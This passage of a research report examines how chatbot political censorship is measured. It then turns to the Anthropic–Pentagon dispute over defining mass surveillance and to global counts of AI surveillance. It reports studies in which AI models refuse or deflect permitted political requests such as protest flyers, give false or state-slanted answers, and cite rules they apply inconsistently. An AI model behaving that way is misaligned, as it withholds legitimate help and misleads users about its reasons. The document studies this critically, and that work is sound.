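Reviewers also need a standard for deciding which removals are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues count a removal as wrong if it breaks the platform's own rules. That is a reasonable way to check a company's promises, but it doesn't measure censorship. If WeChat's filter blocked exactly the messages that the Chinese government wanted it to block, its precision by that standard would be 100%. To apply the Article 19 test, reviewers would have to judge the rule as well as the decision to remove a post.

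Finally, removal counts can leave out posts that never appeared. In an earlier Citizen Lab study, Jason Q. Ng tracked more than 36,000 public posts on WeChat to see which disappeared. Some sensitive keywords were surprisingly rare among both the deleted and the surviving posts, which suggested that a filter was stopping posts with those keywords before publication. Self-censored posts are missing too, and leave no record on any server. A fall in removals could therefore mean that a platform has become more tolerant, that it now filters posts earlier, or that its users have learned what not to write.

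## How is censorship by chatbots measured?

Researchers measure censorship by chatbots by writing their own questions, putting them to several models and comparing the answers. They need to do this because only the person who asked finds out when a chatbot declines a request, whereas a platform usually keeps a record of the posts it deletes. They have found that Chinese models often withhold or distort information about Chinese politics, and that several American models are less willing to criticise repressive governments than free ones. The amount of censorship they find depends on which answers they count as censorship, and their tests cannot show whether anyone intended it.

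### Six ways to withhold information

A chatbot can withhold information without openly refusing. The examples in the table come from Pan and Xu, Ablove and colleagues, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), and *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

| Form | Example | Found by |
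|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama 4 Maverick would not write a protest flyer about the King of Cambodia | Oversight Board |
| Evasion | Kimi was asked to help organise a lawful petition in Chinese cities and pointed to official channels instead | *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* |
| Short or incomplete answer | A Chinese model described internet regulation in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites | Pan and Xu |
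| False answer | A Chinese model said no official information showed that Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, was one | Pan and Xu |
| One-sided framing | Kimi K2.5 began to describe Australia's view of the world order, then praised the Chinese Communist Party's | CEIAS |
| Deletion by a filter | Qwen wrote that Xi Jinping leads China, and the website replaced the answer with an error message | Ablove and colleagues |

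Most studies count only some of these forms. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) count only "hard censorship", meaning explicit refusals that they can attribute to political sensitivity, and leave out omissions and selective framing. They separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which a model says it does not endorse something but helps anyway. Explicit refusals are the easiest form to count, but a model that never refuses could still give false or one-sided answers to every political question.

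### Where the restrictions enter

A chatbot's restrictions can come from the text it first learns from, later training, hidden system instructions, or a separate filter that can block the question or the answer. If a government has removed some subjects from the training text and filled it with its own views on others, the model can learn those gaps and that slant even if no one at the company intended it.

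Chinese regulation encourages companies to use several of these routes at once. According to CEIAS, a company must submit a test of 2,000 questions before releasing a model to the public. The model must either refuse or stay within official limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, in which case a model could pass while refusing many innocent questions about politics.

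A filter on a company's website affects only the people who use that website, whereas restrictions learned in training are present in every copy of the model, including those used outside China. Evidence conflicts on how easily other developers can remove these restrictions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to do so. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, trained on the first model's answers, that said there was. This kind of training, called distillation, may not pass on a restriction if few of the answers touch on the forbidden subject.

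### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu based their 145 questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events covered in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. They tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

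One study counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time, but it counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals and misses refusals of 100 characters or more.

They also counted answers that were completely inaccurate because the key facts were missing. For example, an answer about George Orwell's *1984* had to identify the book as a novel and name its author. These judgements agreed with human ones 83% of the time.

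The last column of the table shows the inaccuracy rate recalculated as a share of the questions each model answered, assuming that no refusal was counted as an inaccurate answer.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 34% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT models | Under 3% | 6–10% | 6–10% |

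BaiChuan looks the most censored if we count refusals. If we count inaccurate answers, DeepSeek looks the most censored, and BaiChuan looks no worse than the GPT models. BaiChuan does well on this second measure partly because it answered so few questions. Its error rate on those it did answer was at least twice that of the GPT models.

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. This is weaker evidence of censorship, because a short answer can contain everything the user needs. Inaccurate answers are also ambiguous evidence, since the GPT models made mistakes too and presumably were not instructed to hide Chinese history.

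The gap is smaller on Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the explanations that Chinese customers want something different or that the models lack ability. But it doesn't fully separate deliberate restriction from missing training data, because censors have removed material on the same sensitive subjects, such as dissidents and protests, from the Chinese web.

Comparing languages helps with that problem. A model that lacked information only in Chinese should answer much more freely in English, but switching to English made much less difference than switching to an American model.

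ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that regulation made later models more restrictive. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

### Answers that disappear

Pan and Xu sent their questions through a programming interface, so they may have missed restrictions on the companies' own websites. When they tried the websites by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of subject and then erased the whole conversation.

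To study this kind of blocking, Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, with help from three experts on Chinese censorship. They put all 240 versions to five Chinese services, five times each, in March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, so they could read text that the websites had received but did not display.

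The services blocked some questions immediately, some after a web search, and others while the answer was still arriving. In the last case, the browser had often received most of the answer before the website removed it. Baidu-Chat's server sent complete answers, but its website sometimes displayed only the first word or two.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
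| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

These percentages would be lower if Ablove and colleagues had asked each question only once. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but it blocked 42% of all attempts (504 of 1,200).

The difference arises because filters that check answers are inconsistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked the answer all five times in only 29 of those cases. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions trigger the filter. Blocks on the question itself were much more consistent because the question never changed. For instance, four of the services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in Chinese. "May 35th" is a coded reference to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown.

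Researchers can use the traffic records to tell filtering from the model's own refusals, which is often impossible from a screenshot. When DeepSeek's filter blocked a question, the user saw what looked like an ordinary refusal. The records also show that missing knowledge wasn't the reason for the censorship when the filter deleted a correct answer.

The study did not count the models' own refusals, so Doubao's low figure shows only that its filter rarely intervened. The model itself may still avoid political subjects.

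### Requests to criticise a government

The Oversight Board asked whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. It wrote seven requests: two for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for content that justified or depicted violence.

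Each request named one of 40 leaders or institutions, four from each of ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board made each request five times, 14,000 in total, and received 13,524 responses. The remaining requests failed for technical reasons.

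| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violence | 94% | 92% |

The difference appeared only in requests for criticism. Averaging all seven requests would give refusal rates of roughly 48% and 54%, so reporting only an overall rate would have hidden most of the difference.

The Board wrote a separate definition of refusal for each request. If a chatbot was asked for a flyer criticising the government and wrote one praising it, that counted as a refusal. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, an answer that gave both sides equally and reached no conclusion also counted. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay neutral on politics might call that a good answer, and would get a much lower refusal rate from the same data.

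Seven classifiers, one for each request, labelled the responses. The Board developed them on 1,090 responses that people had labelled, then checked them on another 390. Two reviewers labelled each of the 390 without seeing the other's decision or the classifier's. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, and the classifiers matched the final human decision 97% of the time, missing five refusals and wrongly labelling five other responses as refusals. Errors this rare could not have produced a gap of 20 percentage points, especially as they were not concentrated in any one group of countries.

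The Board ran the models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly in the US, and sent its requests from Australia with the services' extra filters switched off. The gap must therefore come from the models themselves, or from something else that these versions share, and not from those filters, DeepSeek's website, or the user being in a country that bans criticism.

The models differed enormously, as the rates for requests for criticism show:

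| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) was more restrictive than DeepSeek. But when asked for opinions about China's leaders and institutions, DeepSeek V3.2 gave 60 clear answers, all favourable, while Claude Sonnet gave 31, of which about 3% were favourable. DeepSeek might therefore be more helpful to a user who wanted a protest flyer, but Claude would give a fairer assessment of the Chinese government.

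### Slanted answers from state media

A model may favour a government because of the text it was trained on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined this possibility with several methods.

In one study, researchers searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

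Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public. To test whether it included similar material, the team gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. This suggests that the material was in their training data, but does not show how much of it there was.

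In an experiment, the team then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, further training on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article about the study, reports that after 64,000 documents the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

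This is strong evidence that state media can slant a model's answers even if nobody trains it to refuse or adds a filter. It doesn't show how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state media, because those models learn from far more varied text and go through much more training afterwards.

The team compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people rated the answers without knowing the original language of each, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers about governments in countries with little press freedom tended to be more favourable in the local language than in English. State media could explain this, but so could other differences between what people write in each language. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the team has since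 found similar patterns in newer models.

None of this counts as censorship under Pan and Xu's definition, because no government required the American companies to restrict anything. It is closer to what Margaret Roberts calls flooding, since a large volume of official material drowns out other views. Osmonbekov points out that the study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

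### Changing only the country

Of these studies, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, from September 2026, tested the most recent models. Its ten models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Developers have since released newer ones.

The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in several versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. One version was about China, another about a foreign democracy and a third about an invented place. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

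| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were clearly reacting to the mention of China, and so were the American models, though much less often. A model that was just cautious about politics should treat all three versions alike. A reluctance to discuss real places can't explain the pattern either, since the models treated the foreign and invented places similarly.

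The researchers also varied whether a request involved organising other people. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that involved organising and 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Similarly, King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors removed posts about protests whichever side the posts took. However, the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so they were less selective than those censors.

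The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as well as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

A count that includes deflections could still miss answers that discuss the wrong subject at length. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places, and had Claude score how far material about China displaced the subject. On sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi K2.5's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's switched to official Chinese messaging, whichever country the question concerned. On the ten topics where this happened most, the average rate was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar difference between languages for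 Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

The ranking in the CEIAS study depended on the topic as well as the language. On the ten topics, Qwen 3.5 inserted official messaging about 14% of the time, compared with 83% for Kimi in Mandarin. But when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan, Qwen did so in 86% of its English answers, the highest rate of the four.

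CEIAS asked each question only once in each language. It used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to models run by various companies. Those companies may add their own system instructions, so the results show what an OpenRouter user might see, but the same models could behave differently elsewhere.

### Is it censorship or something else?

A chatbot's refusal to write a protest flyer could reflect political censorship, concern for someone's safety, a legal requirement, a lack of information about the subject or a policy of staying out of politics. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and more than one can apply to the same refusal.

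**Ignorance** is the easiest to test. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* asked Chinese models whether each request involved organising people, instead of asking them to carry it out. Three of the four answered every time, and 95% of the time they correctly recognised criticism that involved no organising. They could therefore make a distinction that their refusals often didn't follow. A similar check would help with factual questions, because a model that can name Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize in English but not in Chinese has the information.

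**Safety caution** is harder to rule out. One approach is to compare political requests with other risky requests of similar severity. In the same study, Chinese models refused more than American ones overall, and the gap was 18 points larger for political requests. But shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models produced an extra gap at least that large 24% of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the extra gap disappeared.

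Swapping the country is a better test, but it can't settle whether a model is censoring, because political activity is more dangerous in some countries. The Oversight Board found that when models advised against protesting, their reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of cases for restrictive governments and 12% for permissive ones. Advice about risk is reasonable for someone in Riyadh, but the Board's requests came from Australia, and risk is a poor reason to refuse a flyer for a demonstration in Brisbane.

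Yadav and colleagues try to separate safety from censorship by removing the potentially harmful part of a request. They reduce each political prompt to its topic and ask whether the model can answer questions about that topic. If a model still refuses, they count it as censorship. They summarise the change with this formula:

S = 1 − (refusal rate for topics ÷ refusal rate for original prompts)

If a model refuses 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the topics, S is 0.75, meaning that the refusal rate is three-quarters lower for the topics. Most of the seven models tested showed some censorship. The test probably misses a lot of censorship, because a model can agree to discuss Tiananmen Square and then refuse the first real question about it.

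**Legal compliance** can be censorship, which Pan and Xu define as compliance with a certain kind of law. When the Board asked for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty. Those laws don't bind a user in Australia, and the Board considers them incompatible with the right to free expression in Article 19. But local law doesn't explain the whole pattern of refusals. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. A general tendency to refuse requests about subjects that are sensitive in China would fit that result better.

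**Political neutrality** should at least be consistent across leaders. A model that refuses to criticise any leader is neutral, even if it is unhelpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, and once gave as its reason that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers requested against both Donald Trump and King Charles, and none against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro also cited a general rule against attacking world leaders when it refused to criticise Xi, but wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles.

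These cases show that the models did not consistently follow the rules they cited, but they don't show why the models refused. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, even when it sounds confident. A model that cites Thai law may have learned to avoid the subject for some other reason and then produced a plausible explanation. Classifying refusals by the reasons that models give would therefore be a mistake, as would treating a mention of the law as proof that a company chose to enforce it.

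### Why the tests do not prove intent

The same refusal can result from a government order, a company's caution or a pattern in the training text. All of these tests measure what a model does, and most start after its developer has made the relevant choices. Waight and colleagues changed the training themselves, but although their results show how training on state media can affect a model, they don't establish what any company intended.

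Filters come closest to showing intent, because a company has to build them and decide what they should catch. Ablove and colleagues' records therefore show that the companies meant to block something, but not that anyone meant to block a particular question. For example, DeepSeek consistently deleted its answers to "Who is the leader of China?", probably because they contained Xi Jinping's name. It is hard to see why a censor would hide who leads the country, so this looks more like a crude filter than a considered decision.

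Better evidence would have to come from companies and governments. Researchers could learn a lot from the 2,000-question tests that Chinese companies submit, or from versions of a model saved before and after a new rule took effect. The Oversight Board wants AI companies everywhere to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. These disclosures would help identify restrictions that a government requested, but would not reveal a slant that a model learned from state media, because there may have been no request to disclose.

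## When does analysing people's data become mass surveillance?

An agency can learn a great deal about people without tapping a phone or asking a judge, by buying records that apps have already collected and having a language model search them. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out partly over whether the military could use Claude this way. The dispute made it clear that there was no agreed definition of mass surveillance.

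### What each side wanted

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive was mainly worried about data that the government can already obtain legally. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. But Anthropic did not object to all analysis of Americans' data. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work, which can also collect Americans' messages to people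 abroad.

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but this wording did not rule out data bought from brokers. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial data.

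The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still let the military collect data on many Americans. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that the military bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of them were American, the purchase would cover nearly a million Americans, yet the military could say that it was looking for foreigners and collected the Americans' data incidentally. The word "surveillance" is also a problem, because the government has long argued that it means collecting data, not searching it afterwards.

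The courts have not settled the question. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She did not have to define mass surveillance to reach that ruling. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. That was a separate case about a different procurement rule.

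### American law and purchased data

Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as which numbers were on a call and how long it lasted. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected such records for almost every phone call in the US. It relied on a law that let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and argued that every call record was relevant because a few might later be useful. Congress restricted the programme after Edward Snowden exposed it, and later closed it.

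In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that constitutional privacy protections do not cover some records that people share with a bank or phone company. It limited this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location history. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to shorter periods in June 2026, because even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

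Both decisions concern data that the government compels a company to disclose. Agencies can also buy "commercially available information", which brokers gather from apps, websites and public records. One broker paid app developers to include code that sent the broker their users' locations, then sold the data to the US military. Another product let the military draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and follow any of them elsewhere. These examples come from *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing in support of Anthropic by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT.

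Intelligence agencies have offered several reasons why *Carpenter* might not apply to purchases. For instance, the seller may be able to consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes, and intelligence work may count as a special need. As of March 2026, no independent court had ruled on whether the purchases are legal, according to Laperruque. *Chatrie* makes the agencies' position look more awkward, because the government now needs a warrant to demand even a short location history but still claims it can buy years of location data without one.

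### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said a special restriction was unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it the same. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the Pentagon has enough policy on AI to avoid a regulatory vacuum, and that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy.

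Critics reply that surveillance law does not cover data that agencies buy. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what agencies can demand from communications companies, but not what they can buy from data brokers. The main foreign intelligence surveillance law does not explicitly regulate purchases either. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

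Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by mass surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance. It can therefore say that it obeys a ban on mass surveillance while buying location data on millions of people. We learn little from this assurance unless the Pentagon also says what it counts as mass surveillance.

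According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an OpenAI executive said that "the Pentagon has no legal authority" to collect or analyse bulk data on Americans bought from brokers. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 2021 memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. The ACLU and CDT add that the agency's analysts needed only internal approval to search that data.

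The Pentagon's better argument is that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should determine how the military operates. Some of Anthropic's supporters partly agree. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that Congress should protect people's privacy so that they don't have to depend on closed-door contract negotiations. But until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" includes any use it has failed to address.

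### Four definitions and three cases

The narrowest definition covers only compelled bulk collection, such as the NSA's phone records programme. It is clear, and courts know how to apply it, but an agency can avoid it by buying the data.

In *The Situation*, the legal commentator Wittes (2026) notes that "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in American law. For Anthropic's ban, Wittes suggests defining it as secret intelligence-gathering meant to collect bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process. This definition would include such collection even if it was legal, but not the analysis of data that the government already holds.

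A broader definition covers any bulk acquisition of data, including open purchases. Wittes objects that this would include monitoring disease and collecting economic statistics. A definition based on analysis instead applies when someone has turned scattered records into profiles of individuals. The table applies all four definitions to three cases.

| Definition of mass surveillance | Warrant for one suspect's location | Purchased location file on millions of people | Asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest |
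|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled bulk collection | No | No | No |
| Covert bulk collection | No | Yes, if secret and meant to cover Americans | No |
| Any bulk acquisition | No | Yes | No |
| Analysis that profiles people | No | Not until someone analyses it | Yes |

The warrant authorises surveillance, but not mass surveillance on any of these definitions, because a judge has approved it for one person on the basis of evidence. Some warrants are harder to classify. In *Chatrie*, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which is used to identify phones that were near a particular place at a particular time and so also covers people nobody suspects.

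The government and its critics disagree most clearly about the purchased file. An agency that never opens the file learns nothing about the people in it. But once it has the file, it can look up where any of them were months ago, including people it only became interested in later. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Carpenter*, noting that location records let the police look into the past.

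Asking the protest question collects no new data, so it counts as mass surveillance only under the analysis definition. The bulk acquisition definition covers the original purchase of the dataset but not the question. Yet to answer the question, the model may have to assess the political views of everyone in the dataset, most of whom have done nothing to attract attention. Just Security cites studies in which language models accurately inferred people's political views from text that did not state them.

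Wittes reasonably objects to counting analysis as mass surveillance. Few people would want to stop the government from studying vaccination patterns, or from checking where Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing. A researcher could exclude the vaccination study by counting only analysis that singles out individuals. But that would also exclude a model's estimate of how many likely protesters live in each neighbourhood, which the police could use to decide where to send officers.

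A definition of mass surveillance that excludes analysis may leave out most of what an AI company's product does. Claude could help to collect data, for example in a hacking operation. But the Pentagon can buy a location file without a language model, and it needs one to make sense of the file quickly. A ban only on acquiring data would therefore not address the use that worried Amodei most.

### The European approach

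European human rights law does not make everything depend on the distinction between collection and analysis. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case that Big Brother Watch and others had brought against the UK over bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency copies large volumes of communications and searches them. The court described four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and initially keeps them.
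2. It applies search terms to them.
3. Analysts examine the results.
4. The agency keeps, uses or shares what the analysts find.

The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, and that the interference becomes more serious as the process continues. It allowed bulk interception in principle but required safeguards throughout, including independent approval at the start. The UK's system at the time lacked that approval. The court did not accept that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content.

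By the same reasoning, buying the location file would interfere with people's privacy, and searching it for people who might protest would interfere with it more. But the case was about intercepted communications, so the court didn't directly decide which safeguards a purchase requires.

The EU's AI Act instead restricts particular techniques. It bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition cameras, except for three purposes:

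- searching for missing people or for victims of certain crimes, such as abduction
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes.

Even then, the police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without it but must request it within 24 hours. By contrast, Wittes says it is legal in the US to film everyone who approaches the Pentagon and compare their faces with images of known terrorists.

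A regulator can enforce the European rule without deciding whether the cameras amount to mass surveillance. But a rule about one technique does not cover others that do similar harm. The AI Act bans systems that infer individuals' political opinions from biometric data such as their faces. That ban does not cover a model that infers the same opinions from their messages, though data protection law may. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have resolved a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

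### What would a researcher count?

Suppose that in one year an agency obtains 1,000 warrants, each for one suspect's location, and secretly buys a location file on 5 million Americans. It also openly collects vaccination records on 2 million other people to publish regional statistics. It uses a language model to search the location file, together with social media posts, for likely protesters, and the model returns 3,000 names.

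| Definition | Mass surveillance that year | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled bulk collection | None | Court records and companies' transparency reports |
| Covert bulk collection | 1 dataset, 5 million people | Leaks and declassified documents |
| Any bulk acquisition | 2 datasets, 7 million people | Contracts, purchase records and public registers |
| Analysis that profiles people | 5 million people screened, 3,000 named | Records of what analysts asked the model |

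The number of questions asked of the data would be a poor measure of the scale of analysis, because a single question can screen 5 million people while a thousand others each concern one suspect. Official figures on collection can also mislead. The US government reports nearly 300,000 foreign targets for one of its main surveillance programmes, but the ACLU and CDT point out that the programme collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in contact with the targets.

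Outsiders would also struggle to get the records they need to count how often people's data is analysed. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude or the risk score that the military version of Claude gave each prompt, and it had no technical means of enforcing its ban on mass surveillance. OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently because its models run in the cloud with its own classifiers, and that staff with security clearance will be involved. It may therefore be able to see more of what the military asks, but outside researchers could not check its count because the work takes place on classified systems.

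## How widespread and how accurate is AI surveillance?

At least 97 countries had AI surveillance systems by early 2022, and London's police alone now scan more than three million faces a year. Police figures suggest that live face recognition rarely flags the wrong person. But they don't measure how many wanted people it misses, and even a very low error rate can mean that most alerts are wrong.

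### Counting countries

The best-known count is the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, introduced in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019). With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, Feldstein worked through 176 countries, searching news stories, company documents, academic articles and campaign groups' reports for three kinds of system:

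- face recognition
- "smart policing", meaning software that uses data to direct police, support investigations or predict crime
- "safe cities", meaning networks of thousands of sensors that send live data to city authorities.

The team counted a country if it had at least one documented system. It ranked its sources by reliability, with major international newspapers at the top, and accepted blog posts and similar material only when several other sources supported them. It left out countries such as Angola, Belarus and Hungary, where the evidence was circumstantial.

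An update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), added social media monitoring.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with any system | 75 | 97 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | Not counted | 38 |

Some of the increase probably reflects the extra category and three more years of sources. An earlier comparison is even weaker evidence of growth. The *Freedom on the Net* report found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in the year to May 2018, and a year later the index found it in 47 of the same 65. Feldstein treats this as rapid growth, but the index had probably also found systems that the earlier report missed, since it seems unlikely that 29 governments all bought their first system in a year.

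The index does not measure how much surveillance a country carries out. A town testing a few cameras counts the same as a national network. Feldstein did not score intensity because so little is known about how governments use these systems that any score would mostly reflect the researcher's judgement.

In 2019, 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries in the updated index were democracies. The index doesn't measure legality or abuse, and these figures don't show that democracies watch their citizens more. Democracies may be richer, and their newspapers are freer to report what the police buy. Feldstein thinks the quality of a country's government matters most for whether it uses the technology repressively.

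The count could be too high or too low because companies differ in what they disclose. Some, such as Huawei, have a reason to advertise their sales, while others keep their contracts secret. The index also excludes automated airport gates and cameras in private places such as shopping centres. It has no category for the kind of purchased data that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. The Pentagon has not revealed how much it buys, but Just Security cites reports that several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

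### From research papers to patents

Another way to study the spread of surveillance is to look at what researchers are developing. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 computer-vision papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. They traced the papers to later patents and looked for those that enabled surveillance.

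The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and the US and China produced far more of them than any other country. Researchers closely read a random subset of 100 papers and patents, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Some described people as "objects", which the researchers think obscures what the technology can do.

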